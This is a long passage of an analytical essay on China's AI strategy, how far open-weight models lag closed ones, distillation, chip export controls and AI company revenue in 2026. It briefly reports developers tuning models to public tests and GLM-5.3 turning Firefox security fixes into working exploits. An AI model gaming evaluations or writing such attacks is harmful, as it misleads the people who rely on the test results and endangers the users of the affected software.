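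The companies are much less restrained. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive in his lifetime. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective in AI. That September he described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Yang Zhilin has also made AGI the aim of his company, Moonshot, and Z.ai, a Tsinghua University spin-off formerly called Zhipu, has the same aim.

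Brookings acknowledges Liang and Wu as exceptions to its claim that Chinese companies talk less about AGI. They are major exceptions because they run two of the country's most important developers. But announcing a goal is easy, and talk of AGI may impress investors in China as much as in the United States. Spending is better evidence of what a company can attempt. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of less than $18 billion a year. Brookings counted $650 billion in planned AI spending for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which averages about nine times as much per company.

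Several Chinese companies want AGI but have far less computing power with which to pursue it. While they try to catch up, releasing weights can keep them well known and bring them users and outside improvements. China is therefore a less pure test of the ecosystem view than it looks, because some of the developers who share their models most freely are hoping for a breakthrough of their own.

### What the adoption figures count

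Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. An earlier version of the question asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes shortly before it was replaced. The new wording therefore seems to have raised the share by more than the next eight months of adoption did.

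Chinese figures that match this question are hard to find, and the best-known ones count people. CNNIC's 515 million users include students who want help with homework as well as engineers who use AI all day. Shares of people and shares of firms can also differ widely in the same economy. If one firm has 1,000 workers, 99 others have five each, and only the large firm uses AI, then adoption is 1 per cent of firms, but 67 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it.

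In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, according to the survey Narayanan cited, while China's 250 million users were about 18 per cent of its population. The comparison is rough, and the Chinese percentage is lower partly because it is a share of the whole population, including children. Even so, China does not seem to have started ahead, and its rapid growth in 2025 may partly have been catching up.

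Judging by the American figures, the Chinese targets would be demanding if they applied to firms. If adoption grew by half a percentage point a month, just under half of American businesses would use AI by the end of 2030, compared with China's target of 90 per cent. Adoption could speed up, as it often does once a technology becomes familiar, but 90 per cent of firms would still be hard to reach at any plausible rate.

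Arcesati suggests that a better measure for both countries is whether each industry produces more per worker. That would take longer to measure, and economists would still have to separate AI's effect from other changes in the industry.

### Ambitions and achievements

Qian thinks Americans regularly overrate Chinese AI by mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the whole country. She was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. She argues that no lead will ever feel large enough if people exaggerate what China has achieved.

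Electricity is one of her examples of a resource that people mistake for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, so many people conclude that it will win a race that needs huge data centres. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and data centres also need advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. More power helps somewhat by letting China run less efficient chips, but the shortage of advanced chips and memory remains the main constraint.

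She makes a similar argument about data. China's huge online population doesn't give its laboratories a matching advantage in training text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and material on apps such as WeChat is closed to outsiders. Later stages of training increasingly depend on specialised data that the country's young data industry is less able to supply. On talent, she reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still doing so in 2025.

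The same criticism may well apply to AI Plus. The plan's 90 per cent target is an ambition, and it is particularly easy to mistake for an achievement because the State Council did not define it. Qian lists diffusion among the areas where she thinks people misjudge China.

The best reply is in the earlier Brookings article, which argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. They have equipped phones with assistants that can operate other apps, and are preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots. Driverless taxis are probably the strongest case. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, reports in the DigiChina forum that they had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, while commercial services ran in only six American cities. She gives much of the credit to regulators, who set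 up test zones and wrote rules for liability and insurance. This achievement involved the slow institutional work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to delay AI.

Still, the number of cities with driverless taxis is a poor guide to the number of journeys, and driverless taxis are a single industry. Qian could reasonably call them another example that doesn't represent the whole country. She is also mainly concerned with whether China can overtake America's best models, whereas Brookings is more concerned with who will make good use of AI. China has promising examples of good use but not yet broad productivity gains.

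### When openness stops paying

Alibaba has offered its Qwen 4 model only through its own service, although its earlier Qwen releases did much to build China's reputation for open models. The Five-Year Plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to become more closed, as Chorzempa noted in March.

The example of the 100 customers suggests why Alibaba might close its models first. It has a large cloud business and, according to Sun, has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design, so it can serve many of the customers it would otherwise lose to other suppliers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have less to gain from closing their models while they are short of chips. Alibaba's closed model shows that the company shares its work when sharing suits it, but one model doesn't prove a wider retreat from open models. Alibaba had already kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025 while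 it released smaller ones.

Developers can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded, so a hospital that built a system on an older Qwen model can keep using it indefinitely. But the hospital can't count on getting the next model, and the old one is much less appealing when competitors can rent something better. An ecosystem that depends on free models needs someone to keep paying to train them.

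AI Plus offers no new technical ability, and its main ideas were never exclusive to China. A month earlier, the American government had published an AI Action Plan that also called for faster adoption and supported open models. The policy is easy to copy, but carrying it out takes trained staff, modern computer systems and years of local spending, and Arcesati notes that many Chinese local governments are short of cash. The companies that release models have gained users and prestige, and domestic chipmakers have gained customers, but together they are a small part of the economy. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the value of China's core AI industry in 2025 at just over 1.2 trillion yuan, roughly 1 per cent of the country's annual output. Even if that industry doubled, the direct gain would be modest. Nearly all of the benefit the State Council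 hopes for has to come from farms, factories, hospitals and offices that do not make AI.

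## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the distance between open and closed models

A hospital or factory that builds on a free model is limited by what that model can do, so China's plan depends partly on how close open-weight models stay to the best closed models. People have argued about this at least since May 2023, when SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away), a leaked memo by Google engineer Luke Sernau.

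The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier. Within weeks, hobbyists had taught it to follow instructions and got it running on laptops. Many of them used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to retrain a model. If $W$ is one of the large tables of numbers in a network, LoRA leaves it alone and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W' = W + BA$$

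A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows, together they hold 65,536, so the hobbyist trains 1/256 as many numbers. Sernau expected free models of this kind to become as good as closed ones, and thought customers would then stop paying for models with restrictions.

LoRA made it cheap to adapt LLaMA but not to build a better base model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, identifies Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model to match GPT-4. Meta released it in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, and needed tens of millions of chip hours to train it. Sernau was right that closed laboratories would struggle to keep their methods secret, but companies with thousands of chips did the copying that mattered.

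Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. A frontier laboratory begins each era with a much better model, and others then work out what it did and catch up. They chose separate tests for each era and ran most of them themselves, using software and hardware from the time. With each new era, the time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved. But three eras give only two comparisons, and by the time an open model matches the first closed one, the closed laboratories usually have something better.

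### How to compute a lag

Suppose a developer releases an open model on date $D$ and it scores $S$. Let $T$ be the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least $S$, and let $F(D)$ be the best closed score on date $D$. Then

$$\text{lag} = D - T \qquad\qquad \text{gap in points} = F(D) - S$$

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this to the Intelligence Index, the company Artificial Analysis's average of models' scores on several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

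A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 57. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third overall, three points behind Fable 5. The first closed model to score above 56 was Fable 5, which took first place on 9 June, so by this formula K3 was 37 days behind when it was announced.

The gap in points and the lag in time can also change at different speeds. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score five months before. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points while the lag grew by three days. A sudden advance by a closed laboratory widens the gap at once, but the lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up. If the closed laboratories made almost no progress for a year,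 an open model could be a year behind and still score nearly as well.

These lags all measure how long ago a closed model reached a level that an open model has now reached, so they can't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

### The measurements of 2026

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. To calculate the 2026 figure, it took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores were uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

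The four-month figure depends on this generous rule for ties. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Using data up to 1 September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, calculated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a lag of

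$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

Mozilla also estimated that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Few measurements can reliably be extrapolated that far. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

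The best-documented tests of a single skill come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Models had five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it.

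The other test was a complete attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it found for models released between January and September 2025. However, closed models made some of their largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before those jumps.

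The next leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months as of 16 October. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this is only weak evidence that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch AI found a similar lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of partly built IKEA furniture.

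Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, has tracked open releases since May 2024. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he uses one fixed index, because Artificial Analysis often revises its main one, and measures how far each model trails closed models on the day its developer makes the weights public. Most were two to six months behind. K3 was 95 days behind, Amazon's Ergo 175, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

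An open model's lag is shortest on release day and grows until a better open model replaces it. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, but by 3 December no better open model had replaced it and the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is just 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. The Llama release also ended a 16-month wait for an open model as good as GPT-4. Both figures can be right, but a company that needed a free model as good as GPT-4 would have cared about the 16 months.

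| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many tests, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
| AISI, July | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber tests, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics, December | Fixed index, on release day | 2 to 6 months; K3.1 Pro 64 days |

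Averages also hide large differences between skills. *Prediction*, a blog post by the software company Doubleword, forecast that someone would release an open model at the frontier on 3 December 2026. It found that the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but the average across all 18 of its sets of tests had stayed just under five months, and most lags outside coding had grown. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index was 337 and Claude Fable 5.2's was 368.

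### Why a gap of 3 points became 12

K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the frontier on the Intelligence Index. Simon Willison, a software developer who reviews new models on his blog, reported that it scored 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two points above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In October Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of the index, and the gap between the best closed and best open model widened to 12 points.

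Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, while K3.1 Pro's weights had stayed the same. It had already begun changing them in September, when it added more private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models no longer differed much (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 of the index has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The Artificial Analysis method page describes private tasks in at least two of the tests, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which together make up a fifth of the index.

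Private tests are probably part of the reason for the wider gap, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. But harder tests would have widened it even if nobody had trained on the old ones. Two models that score 94 and 92 on an easy test might be 20 points apart on a harder one. The gap also depends on the scoring formula. On AA-Briefcase, graders compare two models' work on long office projects, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings. The index divides rating differences by 2,000 and gives this test a weight of 15 per cent. A lead of 133 rating points, enough to win about two comparisons in three, therefore adds only one point to the index, so AA-Briefcase alone is unlikely to explain nine points.

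Another test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions and penalises made-up answers. Chinese models lost ground on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. DeepSeek-R1 had the same weakness in early 2025, when it matched o1 in maths but answered far fewer factual questions correctly, so this part of the gap seems real and fairly old. Tom's Hardware gives the later scores as 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro. That widens the gap from 12 points to 18, but Fable 5.2 is a newer closed model, so the increase doesn't come from the revision.

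The revised index is probably a better guide to which model to use for difficult work today. Raschka's fixed index is better for comparing the lag in 2024 with the lag in 2026, though its tests will become less useful as they get easier for the best models and more questions leak.

### What the scores leave out

People post test questions online, so the questions can end up in a model's training text by accident. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on well-known tests. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise public scores, and this makes the measured lag too short. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 tests in Moonshot's own results for K3. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Moonshot chose which tests to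 publish. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi expected the model to do worse in practice than on tests and guessed that it was about six months behind.

The test setup can raise or lower a model's score. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But Moonshot reported all of K3's scores at maximum effort, which Zvi says typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol need for similar tasks. Tom's Hardware describes a comparison of coding agents that used the same harness for every model. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 and scored roughly four points below Opus 4.8, so its good coding results were not simply due to a favourable setup.

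Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so public indexes can't include them. Anthropic had three unreleased models by October 2026. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that is four months behind the product is seven months behind the company. Open developers also take time to prepare a release, so the true difference may be smaller. But they generally have less reason to wait than a closed laboratory, which may hold a model back because it is dangerous or useful for research.

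Most people who can download K3 can't run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips. On the old Intelligence Index, the best open model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. Unless it can afford a small data centre, a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers is much further from the frontier than K3's lag suggests.

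### How followers keep up

Published research keeps the gap small. Chinese companies describe their methods in detail, so each can build on what the others learned. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists a technical report and free software that Moonshot released with K3, including tools for running many agents at once. Moonshot claims that, by its own measure, the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same compute. Much of K3's improvement also came from making the model bigger. Zvi notes that a preliminary Epoch score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and he thinks Moonshot will need time before it can increase the size that much again.

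Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model without knowing how its owner made it. The developer collects a large number of questions, such as programming problems, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, for example code that fails its tests. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers token by token, which means reducing

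$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $p$ is the probability that the student gives to $y_t$. A token that the student gives a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the total. After training raises that probability to 80 per cent, the token adds only 0.22.

A student model learns faster if its developer can see the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible token. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "rises" 70 per cent of the time and "climbs" 20 per cent. Each answer shows only one choice, so the student needs many answers to learn these probabilities from text alone. Closed laboratories usually sell only the text, and often hide most of the reasoning behind it.

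Text alone is still very useful, because it gives the student good solutions that it would rarely find by itself. For example, the smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers did much better than the one it trained with reinforcement learning alone. Further reinforcement learning can take a student beyond its teacher on some tasks, but somebody else must build the teacher before distillation can begin.

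Zvi thinks Moonshot clearly used distillation from Claude for K3, probably mostly from Fable, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation. This is plausible because Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to use its answers in the long first stage of training but perhaps enough in the later stages. The Decoder reports that K3 was far behind the frontier in maths and in a British test of cyber ability, and suggests this could be a sign of distillation. That seems weak evidence, since less training in those subjects would produce the same pattern.

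### The controls of November 2026

American export rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. News reports in November 2026 described the effects of tighter American rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. If both reports are accurate, the tighter rules are keeping usable chips from developers who want them.

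Closed laboratories have made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble because American companies hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months if these obstacles persist, but does not explain how it arrived at that figure.

A rough calculation can test it. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of $f$ each year, and new rules leave followers with $1/k$ of the compute they would have had. If nothing else changes, they will reach each level later by

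$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln f} \text{ months}$$

Losing half their compute would delay followers by 4.6 months under Ho and colleagues' estimate of $f = 6$, turning a four-month lag into almost nine. The delay would be 7.6 months with $f = 3$ and 3.6 months with $f = 10$. A nine-month lag is therefore a reasonable guess if the controls halve Chinese companies' training compute, but nobody outside those companies seems to know whether the controls will do that.

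The same formula has predicted past models' lags poorly because it leaves out what followers learn from the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. With $f = 6$, Moonshot should have been about 16 months behind, yet K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the error would have to be very large to explain the difference between the predicted and actual lag. Followers seem to get a lot of help from more efficient designs, published methods and probably distillation. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* points out that a shortage of chips can even encourage efficient designs. Controls on chips alone may therefore be less effective than the formula suggests, but adding controls on distillation could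 make them considerably more effective.

Chinese chips won't fill the gap soon. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, but Tom's Hardware credits Nvidia's Rubin with 25 times the calculating speed of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at low precision. Rubin has only twice the memory and about five times the memory bandwidth. The speed of running a model often depends more on moving data than on calculation, so the Ascend should be less of a handicap for serving customers than for training. The investor Tomasz Tunguz says that open and closed models were nearly level for almost a year after R1, until the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips helped the closed laboratories move ahead. Rubin, which comes after Blackwell, could have a similar effect.

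Raschka's index provides a simple check on the forecast. Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026, so the lag will reach nine months at the start of June 2027 if no better open model has appeared by then. One postponed release from Z.ai would not be enough to produce that lag, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and several others would also have to fail to improve on K3.1 Pro.

### Permanent catch-up

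Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in a February 2026 essay that open models will always be behind closed ones. His *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) includes the essay, and PulseAugur's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* summarises it. He put the lag at about six months and found it surprisingly stable, given how much more money the leading American laboratories have. He later became more pessimistic, and in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he expected closed American laboratories to draw clearly ahead, although he accepted that there was strong evidence for the abilities of recent open models.

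The measurements support Lambert on the past. Estimates of the average lag have stayed between about three and six months while models improved enormously. They don't explain why the lag should be permanent, but companies' commercial incentives suggest a reason. A company that is behind can gain users by giving its model away, whereas a company that is ahead can charge for access. Meta released Llama openly but sells access to its newer Muse Spark, and Alibaba kept Qwen 4 closed. If Moonshot built the best model, it might well keep it closed too. Open models could then remain behind permanently, even though a company that used to release them had taken the lead.

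So Lambert may be right about open models without being right about the companies that make them. It is much harder to judge whether those companies could lead, because nearly every lag in this record measures how long they took to reach a level someone else had already reached. They knew the level was possible, often had a rough idea of the method, and could usually buy answers from a working model. A four-month lag is therefore good evidence that a company would be four months behind if someone else built AGI, but almost no evidence of how long it would take to build AGI without that help.

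A few signs suggest that open developers do more than follow the closed laboratories. DeepSeek invented GRPO, the training method behind R1, and Mozilla reports that K3 came first when developers voted on code for websites. These contributions are useful but fall well short of a new general ability. The evidence would be better if an open developer set a record on a broad set of private tests, or kept improving at the same rate while the closed laboratories paused.

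K3 was a large model, but its progress stayed on the trend that Chinese models were already following. Anyone may copy its weights, but only a few companies could have made them, because that took a very large training run and the skills to manage one. Moonshot gained enough attention to tell investors that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to Bloomberg.

Hackers may benefit too. Software projects often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model can block a customer who does this, but Z.ai can't stop people from using copies of GLM-5.3 they have already downloaded. AISI estimates that open models now lag closed ones by four to seven months, which it treats as the time defenders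 have to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

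## What a lead and an open ecosystem have each been worth

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best closed ones, but many customers pay heavily to avoid the wait. The 2026 market gives a rough idea of what those months are worth to the leading companies. The value of the open-weight models is harder to estimate.

### What the leaders earn

Anthropic put its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the company multiplies 28 days of usage charges by about 13 and one month of subscriptions by 12. No outsider has verified the figure. Anthropic recorded $17 billion of revenue in the three months to the end of September, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the October figure is believable for a company growing this fast.

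OpenAI's figure comes from unnamed sources. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI's run rate at roughly $50 billion in September, below the $70 billion that had circulated. Investors had reached the higher figure by applying a reported 70 per cent rise in revenue to an earlier figure of $40 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their run rates differently, so Anthropic's lead in revenue may be larger or smaller than it looks.

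Little of the money is profit yet. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, Anthropic took in $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, leaving about 41 cents of each dollar of revenue for everything else. PYMNTS reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, but The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out costs such as shares given to staff.

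Staying ahead is also expensive. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. At October's rate, it takes in about $27 billion every four months, which is roughly how long open models take to catch up. Some customers would stay with an overtaken model out of habit or for the support, but many would leave, so Anthropic has to keep paying for better models.

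Investors disagree about how long it can do this. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion after their first day of trading on 19 November. New Constructs, a research firm, had estimated the company's value at $150 billion, less than two years of revenue at the present rate.

### How much people use open models

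*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through the Hugging Face site. By March 2026 people had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models for 723 million. The report also counted derivatives, which are models that other people make by training an open model further. Chinese models were the base for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026.

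Downloads are a poor measure of use. A program that fetches a model for every software test adds one to the count each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one in total. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with Kimi K3. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, so he has a reason to stress China's lead, but the other measures he and Brand collected show the same trend.

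Token counts are closer to actual use. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In February, MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* (2026) reported research by Frank Nagle and a co-author in which closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report by two House committees, according to which 60 per cent of American token requests on the service went to open models by August, most of them Chinese. The two figures cover different customers, so they can't give a growth rate, but open models have probably gained a good deal. OpenRouter is also an unusual sample, because it is likely to attract customers who compare prices, and it misses companies that buy directly from Anthropic or run open models on their own machines.

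Shares of spending look very different from shares of tokens. If open models handle a share $o$ of the tokens, and closed models cost $p$ times as much per token, closed models receive this share of the money:

$$\frac{(1-o)\,p}{(1-o)\,p + o}$$

Nagle says organisations pay six times as much for a closed model as for an open one, and the House report found price differences of up to 30 times. If open models do 60 per cent of the work on a service like OpenRouter ($o = 0.6$), closed models still receive 80 per cent of the spending at six times the price and 95 per cent at 30 times.

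Revenue leaves out much of the benefit to users. A firm that replaces a $600 closed model with a $100 open one and gets the same results saves $500, but the AI industry's recorded revenue falls by $500.

### Why both kinds of model can grow

How much extra a customer should pay for a better model depends on the task. Suppose a frontier model completes 80 per cent of a firm's programming tasks, an open model completes 60 per cent, and each completed task is worth $50. The frontier model is worth $10 more per task attempted, so the firm should be willing to pay $6 per attempt for it even if the open model costs 20 cents. If the firm is sorting emails instead, a correct result may be worth 10 cents, and the two models may get 99 and 98 per cent right. The better model is then worth a tenth of a cent more per email, so almost any difference in price outweighs the benefit.

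This fits Nathan Lambert's argument that open and closed models will grow in different uses. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle thinks most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for a small improvement, but Anthropic's revenue suggests that many have tasks like the programming example. Closed models don't keep their advantage on those tasks for long, and once an open model can also complete 80 per cent of them, the closed laboratory has to find harder work that customers will pay for.

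Competition among companies that host open models pushes prices toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out. This is good for users but leaves the models' developers with little money to build the next one.

Companies that make their money from other products can afford to fund open models. The newsletter A Letter a Day gives the example of Nvidia, which is investing $26 billion in open-weight models. A customer with $100 to spend on AI can spend more of it on computing if no laboratory charges $40 for the model. The argument is partly right, but closed laboratories also spend much of their revenue on chips, so Nvidia loses less than the full $40.

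Cheap open models also help customers who never use them. OpenAI has cut some of its prices to compete with lower-cost alternatives, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. OpenAI told investors that cuts to its cheaper models had increased usage, and that more cuts might follow. Christian Catalini, Susan Athey, David Autor and the other signers of Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* expect open-source AI to bring the world economy large benefits at very low cost. That seems right for sorting emails and for most office work, but it is much less obvious for a model that can help people break into computer networks.

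### Models that a company can withhold

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models so that they can find and fix flaws. In September OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the full functions.

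Both companies gave up sales by doing this, and defenders got more time as a result. Suppose the chosen organisations can halve the number of unfixed flaws in important software every two months. A quarter of the flaws would remain after four months, and about 9 per cent after seven. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber ability range from four to seven months, so even the difference between its low and high estimates could matter a lot.

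But the protection covers only the organisations on the list and the people who use the software they fix. A bank in Nairobi that runs its own unusual system may have to wait for an open model, and criminals will get that model on the same day.

Customers of closed models also depend on decisions they can't control. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's safety standards. That was probably a good decision, but anyone who had planned a product around the model had to change the plan. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that even the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic in 2026 over the terms for military use. A downloaded model is usually weaker, but it avoids this risk because its developer can't withdraw it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries about this permanence when a model is dangerous.

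### The dispute of July 2026

This disagreement reached Washington because of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises an account by the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. According to the newspaper, officials considered options including sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

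On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the text and a later list of more than 200 signers, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The letter takes an almost pure ecosystem view. It argues that America will win by spreading AI through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that no single frontier model will decide the outcome. It also argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models create single points of failure, and that most distillation is a legitimate way to improve a model.

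Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks. It did not sign the letter at first but did so a few days later, while Anthropic did not sign.

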